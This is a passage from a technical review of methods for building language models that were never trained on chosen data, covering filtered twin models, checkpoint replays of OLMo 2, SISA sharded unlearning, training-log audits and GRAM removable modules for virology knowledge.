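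This arithmetic shows that the budgets could explain the disagreement, but not that they do. A 150-million-parameter model trained on 3 billion tokens would have learned less about viruses than one trained on 315 billion, so its filtered twin would have had a smaller gap to close. Changing the budget therefore changes both R and the number it is divided by. The two teams also fine-tuned differently. Rathi and Radford chose the learning rate that closed the gap fastest for each model, whereas Maiwald and colleagues used one setting at every size, which may have suited some sizes better than others. Training one ladder under both budgets would test the explanation directly. Until someone does, an estimate for a larger model should start from the number of tokens, since the share can rise or fall with model size.

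### Released models with and without a twin

Developers have already released biological models with viral data left out. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) describes ESM3, a family of protein models with up to 98 billion parameters. The developers removed sequences unique to viruses, and sequences on the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins, from the training data for ESM3-open, the public version with 1.4 billion parameters. According to Maiwald and colleagues' summary of the comparison with an unfiltered model, filtering made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations but did little harm on other proteins.

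ESM3-open also shows that searching a model's internals can mislead. Bigot and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could tell viral proteins from cellular ones using ESM3-open's representations, even though the model had trained without viral sequences. Viral proteins differ enough from the cellular proteins in the training data for the classifier to separate them. Detecting viral proteins this way is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything about viruses.

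Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, and its developers have not published a version trained with them. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested the 7-billion-parameter version before and after fine-tuning it on viral sequences. This comparison measures how much the model improved, but not how much of the improvement made up for the filtering, because nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done with the viral genomes included.

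Maiwald and colleagues trained their filtered 3-billion-parameter model on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins only, and its average rank correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the original gap to the model's unfiltered twin. But the same training also improved the twin, so the gap narrowed only from 0.116 to 0.091. Without the twin for comparison, most of the improvement would have looked like recovery of the removed knowledge.

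A poor score on viral genomes doesn't show that filtering weakened Evo 2, because there is no score from an otherwise identical model trained without the filter. The smallest protein models predicted viral mutations about equally well with and without viral training data, so someone who had only the filtered model could have wrongly blamed the missing data for its weakness. Without an unfiltered score to aim for, it is also impossible to measure how much further training Evo 2 would need to recover. Another genome model trained on viruses would be a poor substitute for the unfiltered model, since it would also differ in architecture, training length and the rest of its data.

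## Restarting training from a checkpoint saved before the data was seen

Each of the filtered language and protein models described so far took a full training run, but a restart repeats only part of one. The developer loads the weights and optimizer state saved at step t (in each step, the model processes one batch and its weights are updated) and returns the learning rate to its value at that point. Training then continues on the original batches in their original order, with other text in place of the target documents. A second run, the unaltered replay, covers the same steps with nothing replaced. The difference between the two final models is the estimated effect of the target documents.

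The pre-exposure checkpoint has not seen the target documents, but it also lacks all the other training that came after step t. A gap between it and the finished model would mix the effects of both, so testing the checkpoint directly is not enough.

The developer replaces documents instead of deleting them because a deletion would move all the later text forward and change every later batch. A replacement of the same length leaves the rest of the data in place.

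### Replaying OLMo 2 with documents replaced

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, used this procedure to identify which documents a model learns a fact from. They used OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its developers publish the training data, the order of the data and a series of checkpoints. The public checkpoints for the smaller model, OLMo 2 1B, were too far apart, so the team retrained its first 10,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 500. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they started from the public checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000.

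The facts came from ParaRel, a collection of statements such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens", each linking a subject to an object. The model received the subject and the relation, and its answer was the candidate object it gave the highest probability. A fact counted as learned at a checkpoint if the model first answered correctly there and continued to at later checkpoints, up to step 10,000 for the smaller model and step 30,000 for the larger.

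Nadkarni and colleagues then replayed the steps just before that checkpoint, 500 for the 1B model and 150 for the 7B. In one version of the data, they replaced every document that contained both the subject and the object of a selected fact. In another, they replaced every document that contained either one. They ran each version five times, as well as the unaltered replay.

| Model and steps replayed | Facts tested | Documents replaced (both names) | Documents replaced (either name) |
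|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1,500 to 2,000 | 116–121 | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| 1B, 2,500 to 3,000 | 362–367 | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| 7B, 2,000 to 2,150 | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% |
| 7B, 3,000 to 3,150 | 62 | 0.5% | 17.3% |

Replacing the documents that contained both names lowered accuracy at both model sizes, but accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common object for each relation. If the replaced documents had been the model's only source for these facts, accuracy should have fallen to that baseline. Replacing every document that contained either name suppressed learning completely in all four cases.

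Accuracy on the facts the team had not selected barely changed, so the altered data had not made the models worse at the task in general. But the drastic version replaced 28% to 53% of the tokens in the replayed batches, so while it shows that the models learned the selected facts from documents that mention the subject or the object, it doesn't narrow the source down much further.

Moving relevant documents forward from later batches made the models learn the facts sooner. In a similar test on science questions, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 11.9% to 59.4% on questions it had learned to answer only later in the original run. The documents therefore contribute to learning, even if removing them from one stretch of training doesn't prevent it.

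### What earlier batches may have taught

The most likely reason for the remaining accuracy is that the models had already trained on text about the same subjects before the restart. OLMo 2 1B trains on about 2.1 million tokens per step, so it had processed about 3.1 billion tokens by step 1,500, and the 500-step replay added just over 1 billion more. When the team tested the model, about three quarters of its training tokens had therefore come from batches the team had not changed. In the replay that ended at step 3,000, the share was five sixths.

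Nadkarni and colleagues chose these checkpoints because the model did not yet answer the questions correctly. That is a weaker condition than never having read the answers, so the checkpoints were not strictly pre-exposure. A model can learn most of what it needs to answer correctly while still ranking a wrong answer higher. A few more documents, or a general improvement in the model's use of language, may then be enough to put the correct answer first.

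The team suggest earlier batches as one explanation and leave testing this to future work. They also suggest that a model may connect information from several documents, none containing both names, and that their search may have missed documents that state a fact in other words.

The researchers checked their matches by asking GPT-5, an OpenAI model, whether a sample of the matched documents contained enough information to answer the question. Depending on the test and search method, between 9.8% and 61.3% did. Many of the replaced documents were therefore irrelevant, which does little harm to the experiment. Relevant documents that the search missed would matter more, but checking the matched documents doesn't show how many there were.

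Even if the replayed model no longer gave any right answers about the facts, it would not be a good stand-in for a model that had never seen them. Accuracy measures only the model's output, and the experiments by Luo and colleagues suggest that what these models learned before the restart could remain after they stop answering correctly. An evaluator would need to fine-tune the replayed model and see whether it learned the facts faster than a model that had never read about them.

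### Identical replays with different results

Retraining from the same checkpoint, on the same batches in the same order, did not produce the same model. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to splitting the work across many GPUs. The GPUs can add partial results in a different order each time, which changes the last digits because computers round after every addition. Further training can magnify these differences.

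The size of the problem is clearest in their study of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they ranked documents by how well their words matched the question and its answer, then replaced the top 1,000. They ran each replay three times. The table gives average accuracy on the questions that the original model had just learned, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Model and test | Unaltered replay (%) | Relevant documents replaced (%) | Majority baseline (%) |
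|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8 ± 0.8 | 76.0 ± 0.6 | 26.9 |
| 1B, OpenBookQA (school science) | 88.7 ± 2.0 | 70.2 ± 3.0 | 27.6 |
| 1B, SciQ (school science) | 89.8 ± 1.4 | 48.3 ± 2.3 | 25.0 |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8 ± 3.7 | 46.8 ± 2.1 | 26.9 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0 ± 4.9 | 65.3 ± 4.1 | 27.6 |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6 ± 2.5 | 50.6 ± 2.4 | 25.0 |

The team had selected questions that the original model answered correctly at the end of the replayed steps, so its score on them was 100% by definition. Unaltered replays, which repeated those steps on the same data, scored 10 to 22 points lower because some of the original model's correct answers were due to luck. The replays also scored between 12% and 21% on questions that the original model still got wrong at that point.

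The altered replay has to be compared with an unaltered replay, not with the original model, because replaying training can lower accuracy even when no documents are replaced. For the 7B model on OpenBookQA, accuracy fell from 100% in the original to 65.3% in the altered replay. Replacing documents accounted for only 12.7 of those 34.7 points, and the other 22 were also lost in the unaltered replay.

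It is also why one replay of each kind is too few. In the same example, the standard error of the 12.7-point difference would be about 6.4 points with a single run of each, so the effect would be barely distinguishable from noise. Three runs of each would reduce the error to about 3.7 points and five to below 3, assuming the standard deviations in the table are about right. The comparison used only 50 questions, and testing more would probably help too.

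Some of this noise is avoidable. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained GPT-2 models so that two runs with the same seed had bit-for-bit identical weights until the data differed, and they confirmed this on two machines. Their models had only 124 million parameters, though, and exact repetition may be slow or impractical for a run on thousands of chips.

Even when the rest of training is repeated exactly, a difference between the original and repeated runs may also not come from the content of the removed data. Speck and Shepard changed one row out of 256 in a single batch and compared the training loss with that of an otherwise identical run. The average difference was about 0.00007 nats ten steps after the change and about 0.01 nats a hundred steps after it, around step 300. Any replacement, relevant or not, causes a similar divergence.

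At the end of training, some of the changed models differed from their twins by 0.052 nats even on a passage that neither had seen. This difference was larger than the passages' own effect at any point Speck and Shepard tested, and it had the same direction in all eight seeds. Comparing changed models with unchanged twins would have produced a convincing but false result. Speck and Shepard avoided this by comparing two changed models that had received different passages. The equivalent for a restart would be to replace the same number of unrelated documents in the comparison run.

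### Adding text that the checkpoint can't have seen

An older version of the method avoids the problem of earlier exposure by adding new data to a restarted run instead of removing old data. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) continued training from checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models with a published training corpus. They trained a control model on the original data and a treatment model on the same data with a few extra sequences inserted. The sequences came from web pages published after the corpus was complete, and the researchers checked that none shared more than a short string of characters with it, so the control model had not been exposed to them.

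The checkpoints needed a usable optimizer state, because with a newly initialized optimizer the first few batches would have influenced the model too much. For most of their experiments, Huang and colleagues therefore went back to an earlier checkpoint, trained from there with a new optimizer, and used the running estimates that optimizer had built up by the chosen step. An evaluator who has only a model's weights could do the same, but would still need the original data.

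One experiment tested whether a model can memorize a passage after training on it once. The team inserted a 256-token sequence into the first batch after the restart and checked every ten steps how much of it the model could continue word for word. Recall peaked between 25 and 100 steps later. At the peak, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced only about 12 tokens with batches of 128 sequences, and fewer with larger batches. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, so a replay that uses smaller batches to save memory will exaggerate how much the model learns from each document. This experiment also used a new optimizer, so even 12 tokens may be too high.

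In the same study, Huang and colleagues examined sequences that appeared to be memorized despite being very rare in the training data. Many were templates, number patterns or slight variants of common text. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the sequence appeared in training could already produce it. Without that checkpoint, an evaluator would have attributed the output to training on that sequence, although the model could work it out from other text.

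The team started from checkpoints at steps 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 and found that later checkpoints memorized longer stretches of text after the same number of repetitions. The OLMo 2 replays that tested factual knowledge all ended by step 3,150. If factual learning follows the same pattern, their results may underestimate how much a more fully trained model would learn from the same documents.

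### How long a single exposure lasts

A replay that stops soon after the target documents measures what a model has just learned, which may differ from what it retains at the end of training. Speck and Shepard measured the difference by training 32 models from scratch, eight for each of four conditions. In three conditions, they replaced one row of the batch at step 200 of 9,536. The new row contained a 194-token passage of ordinary prose about a real person in the first condition, a passage of the same length about an invented person in the second, and random characters in the third. The fourth condition left the batch unchanged.

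Fifty steps later, models trained on one passage predicted it better than models trained on the other. The gap was 0.039 nats for the passage about the invented person and 0.044 for the one about the real person, or roughly 4% more probability per token, and it appeared in all eight seeds. By the end of training, neither gap was detectable.

Only the passage about the invented person provides good evidence that the effect faded. For that passage, the experiment would probably have detected a final gap of 0.025 nats or more, so it would have detected the original gap of 0.039 nats if it had lasted. For the passage about the real person, the threshold was 0.079 nats, nearly twice the original effect, so the full effect could have lasted undetected.

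The change to the weights lasted much longer. At the end of training, the distance between a changed model and its unchanged twin was 44% of the distance between models trained from different seeds. Random characters moved the weights about as far as prose did. The distance between two sets of weights is therefore very little help in determining what a model learned from a document, so a restart experiment needs to compare what the models can do.

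The effects of training on a piece of data last longer when the data is repeated. In a run described below, researchers inserted the answers to benchmark questions early in training and then trained for about another 150 billion tokens. The model's advantage on most of these questions faded, but it was still measurable on those the model had seen 144 times. If a dataset repeats its main facts, a restart should therefore continue to the point where the original run ended if it is meant to support conclusions about the finished model.

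### Ten experiments in one run

Training to the end takes a lot of compute, so Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments in a single training run. They trained a copy of OLMo 2 1B from scratch on 210 billion tokens, using the original starting weights and the original batches except where the experiments changed the data. Those changes affected 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. The run took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs.

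The researchers did not need to train a second model from scratch for the comparison, because the public OLMo 2 run had already used the same data without the experimental changes. They took its checkpoint at step 90,000 and trained it for another 10,000 steps while lowering the learning rate to zero, as they had with their own model. This gave them, in effect, a version of their model without the changes, using a tenth of the compute of a full run. The two models had nearly the same accuracy on benchmark questions that the experiments had not touched, 55.15% with the changes and 55.51% without.

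In one experiment, researchers added texts about four invented subjects to the training data and adjusted the number of texts every 1,000 steps to keep the model's knowledge rising at a set rate. Each subject needed about 6.5 million tokens of paraphrased text, and at the end the model answered only 25% of the questions about the subjects correctly. A restart that removes a small dataset may therefore show no effect simply because the model never learned much from it.

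#### Testing whether the experiments interfere

Sharing a training run is valid only if no experiment changes the result of another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the outcome of each, such as accuracy on questions about the invented subjects, has the same distribution whether that experiment runs alone or alongside any of the others.

The researchers used short restarts to avoid a full training run for every combination of experiments. For each experiment, they loaded the public checkpoint at step 100,000 and trained it for 100 steps with about 1% of the data replaced by that experiment's material. They then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. In the resulting grid, a large number away from the diagonal means that one experiment's data changed another's outcome. A final restart included all the experiments' data at once.

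To judge what counted as a large effect, the researchers trained the checkpoint for 2,000 steps without any changes and recorded how much each outcome varied. They then tried the test on ordinary benchmarks, where they expected interference. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on its harder counterpart, ARC-Challenge, by 6.2 points. They found no interference among their own experiments, and tests on the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2 gave similar results.

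This is reasonable evidence that such experiments can share a run when each concerns a different subject. It is weaker evidence about slow effects, which might take much longer than 100 steps to appear. Bordt and Pawelczyk also advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour. For example, removing two neighbouring areas of biology in one run could make it impossible to tell which removal caused a loss.

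#### A removal that came too late

One of the ten experiments did not fit this test. It involved 1,000 passages that the public model could complete word for word, many of them software licences and other standard text. Bordt and Pawelczyk removed every exact copy of these passages from their full run, but the resulting model still completed 74.4% of them, presumably because it had read many near-copies. Near-copies can cause the same problem for restarts in general.

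The model trained without exact copies from the start could not complete about a quarter of the passages. Part of that loss is probably ordinary variation, since the authors had chosen passages that the public model could complete at one particular checkpoint. But they reported that removing the same texts in a 100-step restart had no significant effect on memorization.

The restart used a checkpoint that had already been trained on 210 billion tokens, including the passages. This was early in the public model's full run of about 4 trillion tokens. The 100 steps without the passages added only 210 million tokens, a thousandth of the training the model had already received. After so little additional training, no change should be expected, whether or not the passages had mattered earlier.

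### When a suitable checkpoint exists

A restart works best for a dataset from a known period that enters training late. Suppose a developer adds an unpublished archive of laboratory reports from 2026 for the last tenth of a run, and all the earlier training text dates from 2025 or before. A checkpoint saved just before the archive is added can't contain anything learned from it. Each replay from that checkpoint repeats only a tenth of the training, and the developer can run it at the target model's full size to the end of the original schedule.

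The date is better evidence that the data was absent than a text search, which can miss a fact stated in different words. But the 2026 reports might repeat findings that researchers had published years before, in which case the restart would show only what the archive added. Testing the checkpoint on questions about the archive would reveal some of this overlap. The developer would also have to replace any later text derived from the reports, including summaries and training examples written by a model exposed to them.

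When knowledge is spread through ordinary web text, however, mentions of it appear throughout the run, because developers usually shuffle such text before training, as OLMo 2's did. Suppose that one document in a million mentions a certain fact and the average document has 1,000 tokens. At 2.1 million tokens per step, OLMo 2 1B would train on about 2,100 documents per step, so the fact would appear roughly once every 480 steps, or some 4,000 times in the full run of about 1.9 million steps.

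A checkpoint from before the first mention would then probably come from the first few hundred or few thousand steps. Restarting there would repeat more than 99% of the run, saving almost nothing over training from scratch. The chance that the first 1% of training contains no mention is about e⁻⁴⁰, or less than one in 10¹⁷. These estimates are for a single rare fact, whereas a whole subject, such as the biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out, would appear in the first batch.

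Restarting from a checkpoint saved after the model has seen some of the relevant data can give misleading results. If the replay is short, the model keeps what it learned from earlier mentions, so the target documents seem to make no difference, as with the software licences. If the replay is long, the model's score may fall far enough to suggest that it doesn't know the subject, even though some of the knowledge remains. Saving more checkpoints would not help if the subject is mixed into every batch. The developer has to separate the relevant data before training begins, then either hold them back until late in the run or, as some sharded systems do, save a checkpoint before each slice of data.

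## Sharded training and exact unlearning

A restart saves compute only if someone kept a checkpoint from before the target data appeared. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which provides such a checkpoint for almost any item in the corpus. They were motivated by privacy laws in several countries that let people ask a company to erase their data, which a model may have memorized. The same procedure can give an evaluator a system that never trained on a chosen item.

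### How SISA works

The developer randomly divides the corpus into S shards, with each item in only one shard, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. The copies exchange nothing during training, so an item can influence only one copy.

The developer splits each shard into R slices. Each shard's model starts from random weights and trains on slice 1, then on slices 1 and 2 together, then on slices 1 to 3, and so on until it has trained on the whole shard. The developer saves a checkpoint before adding each slice. All S models answer each question, and the final answer is chosen by majority vote.

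Suppose someone wants an item deleted from slice 4 of shard 7. The developer removes it, loads the checkpoint of shard 7's model saved after slice 3, and retrains from there. The other shards' models stay as they are, because none of them was trained on the item.

The step that combines the answers must not depend on the training data either. Bourtoule and colleagues tried a controller that learned which models to trust on which questions. It improved accuracy only modestly, and they would have had to retrain it whenever they deleted any of its training data.

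### The cost of a deletion

The team measured the work of retraining by the number of training examples processed, after checking that training time rises in proportion to that number. If ordinary training makes e passes over N items, retraining one of S equal shards processes eN/S examples, so sharding alone reduces the work for a single deletion by a factor of S.

Slicing saves somewhat less than one might expect. The stages grow longer as slices accumulate, so to keep the total at e passes' worth of training, each stage makes 2e/(R + 1) passes over the slices it includes. Stage i then costs

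(2e / (R + 1)) × (i / R) × (N / S).

Deleting an item from slice r means repeating stages r to R, which is a fraction 1 − r(r − 1) / (R(R + 1)) of the shard's training. A random item is equally likely to be in any slice, and averaging over r gives

expected cost = (eN / S) × (2/3 + 1/(3R)).

Slicing saves at most a third of the retraining on average, however many slices there are, because the last stages are the longest and nearly every deletion repeats them. With 20 shards and 50 slices, deleting one random item requires repeating about 3.4% of full training, which is about 30 times faster. For an item in the last slice, the speed-up is 510 times.

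The advantage shrinks quickly when a developer handles several deletions together. A shard contains none of K randomly deleted items with probability (1 − 1/S)^K, so without slicing, the developer must retrain on an average of N[1 − (1 − 1/S)^K] − K items. The table gives Bourtoule and colleagues' results for 20 shards and 50 slices, with 0.003% of each dataset deleted.

| Dataset | Items | Deletions | Speed-up | Accuracy lost (points) |
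|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 250,000 | 8 | 4.63 | under 2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 604,833 | 18 | 2.45 | under 2 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 128,545 | 4 | 8.01 | 16.7 |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 39 | 1.36 | 19.45 (top five answers) |

The speed-ups differ mainly because the number of deletions differs. By the formula, 8 deletions affect about 7 of the 20 shards, and 39 affect about 17. The accuracy losses depend more on how hard the task is. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each shard's model had only about 64 training images per class.

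Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes reduced the average loss in top-five accuracy on ImageNet from 16.14 to 11.77 points. Starting from a pretrained model helped more. When the team trained a model on all of ImageNet and then sharded only a second, smaller image collection, using ten shards lowered top-one accuracy by about 4 points and top-five accuracy by less than 1. But this limited the guarantee of deletion with little compute to the second collection, because deleting an ImageNet image would have meant retraining from the start.

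### A hundred scattered documents

An evaluator usually wants to remove a piece of knowledge, which may appear in many documents. Suppose that 100 documents contain it and the developer assigned them randomly to 20 shards. The chance that a particular shard has none of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so on average 19.9 shards contain at least one. Slicing hardly helps, because a typical shard holds five of the documents and the earliest is probably in an early slice. With 50 slices, the developer would still have to repeat about 93% of the training.

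Using more shards is impractical. With about 145 shards, removing a hundred documents would still affect half of them, and each model would train on 0.7% of the corpus. Removing a whole subject, such as the biology that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out, would involve far more than a hundred documents.

If the developer puts all 100 documents in one shard, removing them takes 5% of the compute of full training. If they are also in the last of that shard's 50 slices, it takes about 0.2%. But the developer must then choose the subject before training and find every document about it, which is the same filtering problem as with a twin pair.

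Bourtoule and colleagues tested a milder form of sorting, which grouped items by how likely their owners were to request deletion. They imagined users in three countries, one with a request rate ten times that of another. The sorting reduced the expected amount of retraining, but accuracy on house numbers fell from 95.7% with random shards to 94.4%.

Sorting documents by subject also makes evaluation harder. If only one model in 20 was trained on the virology documents, the other 19 can outvote it, and the full system may do no better on virology than one trained without them. Testing the virology model alone would avoid the vote, but that model may have been trained on little else. Domain modules inside one network also avoid the vote, but they still require sorting the documents in advance.

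### Why it suits language models badly

If the 550 billion tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used were divided into 20 shards, each model would train on 27.5 billion. A model with 6.9 billion parameters would then train on 4 tokens per parameter instead of 80. If it failed a virology question, the cause could be that its shard contained no virology or that it had trained on too little text. The second effect can be large. On ImageNet, the sharded system lost 19 points although the team had deleted only 39 images. An evaluator should therefore compare the model with others whose shards included virology. If those also fail, the evaluator can't tell whether the missing data made a difference.

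SISA's slicing schedule also assumes many passes over the data, whereas language models are usually trained on most of their text about once. If the total training amounted to one pass and the data were split into 50 slices, the last stage would cover only 4% of the data available to it. It would make more sense to train on each slice once, in sequence. Deleting a random example would then require repeating half of a shard's run on average.

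Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, use this one-pass version to compare the compute needed for deletions with the compute needed to answer queries. With n shards, a deletion takes 1/n as much compute, but every query takes n times as much because all the models must answer. Let T be the compute for an ordinary training run and I the compute for one answer from a single model. Sharding saves (T/2)(1 − 1/n) on each deletion and adds (n − 1)I to each query, so the savings equal the added compute at T/(2nI) queries per deletion.

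For a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens, with 20 shards and 1,000 tokens per query, that is about 41 million queries. A popular product could receive more than that between deletions, but an evaluator with a few thousand test questions would never reach it. The compute needed to answer queries is a good reason not to deploy a sharded language model, but it matters little if the model is only an experimental control.

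Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues also object in *DP2Unlearning* (2025) to the storage the checkpoints need. Twenty shards with 50 slices each produce 1,000 checkpoints. At 12 bytes per parameter for the weights and Adam's running estimates, they would take up about 83 terabytes, which would cost roughly $2,200 a month to store at the lower cloud prices Bourtoule and colleagues quoted in 2019. That is small compared with the cost of pretraining, and the weakness of the individual models is a much more serious problem.

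### Sharding only the fine-tuning data

Several groups have made the method's compute requirements manageable for language models by applying it only to fine-tuning. They keep a pretrained model's weights fixed and train adapters, which are small sets of added weights, on separate parts of the fine-tuning data.

Bannihatti Kumar, Gangadharaiah and Roth (2022), in *Privacy Adhering Machine Un-learning in NLP*, applied sharded training to BERT, an early language model, to classify text. They took 60,000 examples for each of three tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive, and divided the training examples into five shards. Accuracy was 1 to 5 points lower than with fine-tuning all of BERT.

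The paper claims that retraining became 100 times faster, but its timings show a gain of 11 to 13 times. On the film reviews, retraining took 147 seconds instead of 1,580, an improvement of 975%, which the paper prints as 9,748%. That misplaced decimal point is probably the source of the 100-fold claim. Sharding can't explain much of the actual gain if the timings cover the 16 random deletions used in most of the paper's tests, because those would affect an average of 4.9 of the five shards.

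Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues say they can't extend the method to decoder models, which generate text, because it requires combining the models' answers. Averaging the models' probabilities for each next token might solve this, but every model would have to run for every token.

*Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) introduces S3T, a method that removes the need to retrain after each deletion. The developer trains the adapter in the model's last layer on slice 1, freezes it, trains the adapter in the layer below on slices 1 and 2, and continues in this way down the layers. Each adapter therefore depends only on its own slice and earlier ones. To delete an item from slice 3, the developer switches off the third adapter and every adapter trained after it, and keeps the first two.

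Because a deletion from slice 1 would disable every adapter, the developer trains several versions with the slices in different orders. After a deletion, the developer uses the version that loses the fewest adapters. In a test with five shards, 32 slices and eight orders, S3T handled 1.6 times as many deletions as SISA before it needed full retraining.

Switching off adapters to remove slice 3 also removes whatever the model learned from the later slices, so a lower score may not be due to the deleted item. The cleanest comparison uses a version trained on the target slice last.

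The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues state this as an assumption, and the same limit applies to the BERT experiments. Their results on the MMLU exam questions suggest how much pretraining knowledge the guarantee leaves out. Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, scored 50.5% before fine-tuning, 51.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 51.6% with S3T. Switching off every adapter would return the model to 50.5% and leave everything it learned in pretraining intact.

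Muresanu and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and put a few selected training examples in the prompt. To delete one, they redo the selection without it. On a set of questions about sports, a version with two examples took less computation than fine-tuning as long as there were fewer than about 5,200 queries per deletion. This too leaves pretraining untouched. Such methods can provide a control for data such as a company's private records if the same facts were not already in the base model's pretraining data.

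### What a training record can prove

Even a full retraining raises the question of what an outsider can verify. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) considers a developer who gives an auditor a log of the weights and the batch of data at every training step. The auditor recomputes the steps and accepts the log if each result is within a small distance ε of the recorded weights. The tolerance is needed because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

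A dishonest developer can exploit that tolerance. Each update is an average over a batch, and two large batches of similar data have similar averages. For each step that used the unwanted item, the developer finds a batch without it that would have produced nearly the same update, and writes that batch into the log instead. The weights don't change, but the log now records a run that never used the item.

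Thudi and colleagues tried this on single training steps of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged updates differed from the real ones by about 10⁻⁶. Even when they drew the replacements from 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset, the difference stayed below 10⁻⁴.

They conclude that unlearning can't be a property of the weights. If two datasets can lead to the same weights, the resulting model has the same knowledge in either case, and inspecting it can't reveal which dataset the developer used. Exact unlearning therefore certifies how a model was trained but doesn't establish what knowledge it has.

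In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) give this as one reason to abandon the retrained model as a standard, along with the fact that generative models have reproduced copyrighted content without training on it. They would rather have a model that trained on someone's data but comes with a statistical guarantee against revealing it than a model that never trained on the data but might reveal it anyway. That preference is reasonable for a product, but it would not help an evaluator who needs to tell whether knowledge is absent or suppressed.

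The training record is still evidence about exposure, and a never-exposed model is defined by its training history. A research team building a control for its own use has no reason to forge the log. A developer trying to deceive an auditor may find forgery harder than the digit experiment suggests. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) treats forgery as a serious threat, but cites one study that found exact forgery unrealistic and another that argues forgery is difficult and detectable. Bit-for-bit repeatable training, which Speck and Shepard achieved with small GPT-2 models, would also let an auditor reduce the tolerance to zero.

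Hiding a whole subject should be harder than hiding one image. The 1,000 replacement images showed the same ten digits as the rest of the dataset, so the network could learn much the same things from them. A developer who had trained on virology papers would have to find batches without any virology that produced the same updates. The digit experiment did not test anything comparable, such as forging a log without any sevens. Small mismatches between the real and forged updates might still hide some learning, because the auditor starts each check from the recorded weights, so the errors never accumulate.

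An accurate training record can also make the removal of data look more complete than it was. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment, the record established that the model had not trained on exact copies of the removed passages, but the model could still complete most of them, which only testing revealed.

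## One training run with removable modules

Sharding guarantees that most of the system was never trained on a given item, but it leaves each model with too little text. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues published gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that instead trains one model on the whole corpus. It is meant to confine what the model learns about each sensitive subject to a small group of neurons that the developer can delete. GRAM builds on *Gradient Routing*, which lets the developer choose which data update which parts of a network, whereas in ordinary training every batch updates every parameter.

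### How the modules learn

A standard language model is a stack of layers, each with a feedforward network that processes one token at a time. GRAM adds neurons to this network in every layer and groups them into modules, one for each sensitive domain. For an input h, the output is

core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core always runs, as do the attention layers and everything else that the domains share.

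Training changes a module only on batches where that module runs. On a batch of virology text, the shared weights and the virology module both run. Training always updates the module, but it updates the shared weights only with a probability the team sets in advance. On a batch of general text, training always updates the shared weights. In some of these batches, a randomly chosen module also runs and is updated, so that the model handles general text about equally well whichever modules are on.

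To remove virology, the developer sets that module's m to 0. What remains should behave roughly like a never-exposed model.

### Domain text in the shared weights

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simplified account in which only the virology module learns from virology text. In the experiments, the shared weights were also updated on 30% of domain batches in the smallest models and on 50% in the main runs on real data. At 800 million parameters, the team also sampled virology text at three times its share of the corpus, so the shared weights should have trained on virology about one and a half times as much as in a single ordinary pass.

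They still seem to have learned little of it. Roland and colleagues suggest the cause is absorption, in which further learning about a subject tends to collect in a module that has already specialized in it, even when other weights are free to change. They have not tested this explanation directly.

Letting some domain text update the shared weights is deliberate. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) explains that parts of a model that share no parameters can't learn the general capabilities that span a corpus. Roland and colleagues measured the trade-off between removing some topics and retaining others in small models. They used the compute ratio, which is 1 when a model matches the unfiltered one. The ratio was 0.69 on removed topics and 0.88 on retained ones when no domain batch updated the shared weights, and 0.89 and 1.04 when every domain batch did.

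Even the first setting does not make deletion exact, because the modules still run on some batches of general text, where their output affects how the shared weights change. If the developer also turned the modules off for those batches, the shared weights would learn from general text alone, and deleting the modules would leave an ordinary model that was never exposed to the data being removed.

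### Agreement with filtered models

The first experiment used 2 million synthetic children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics each had a module, and the other 44 served as general text. The team compared one 26-million-parameter GRAM model with five filtered models, one trained on general text alone and four trained on general text plus one of the four topics. The table gives compute ratios averaged over these five comparisons. The last column shows the ratio on removed topics after fine-tuning on a small sample of their stories.

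| Method | General text | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
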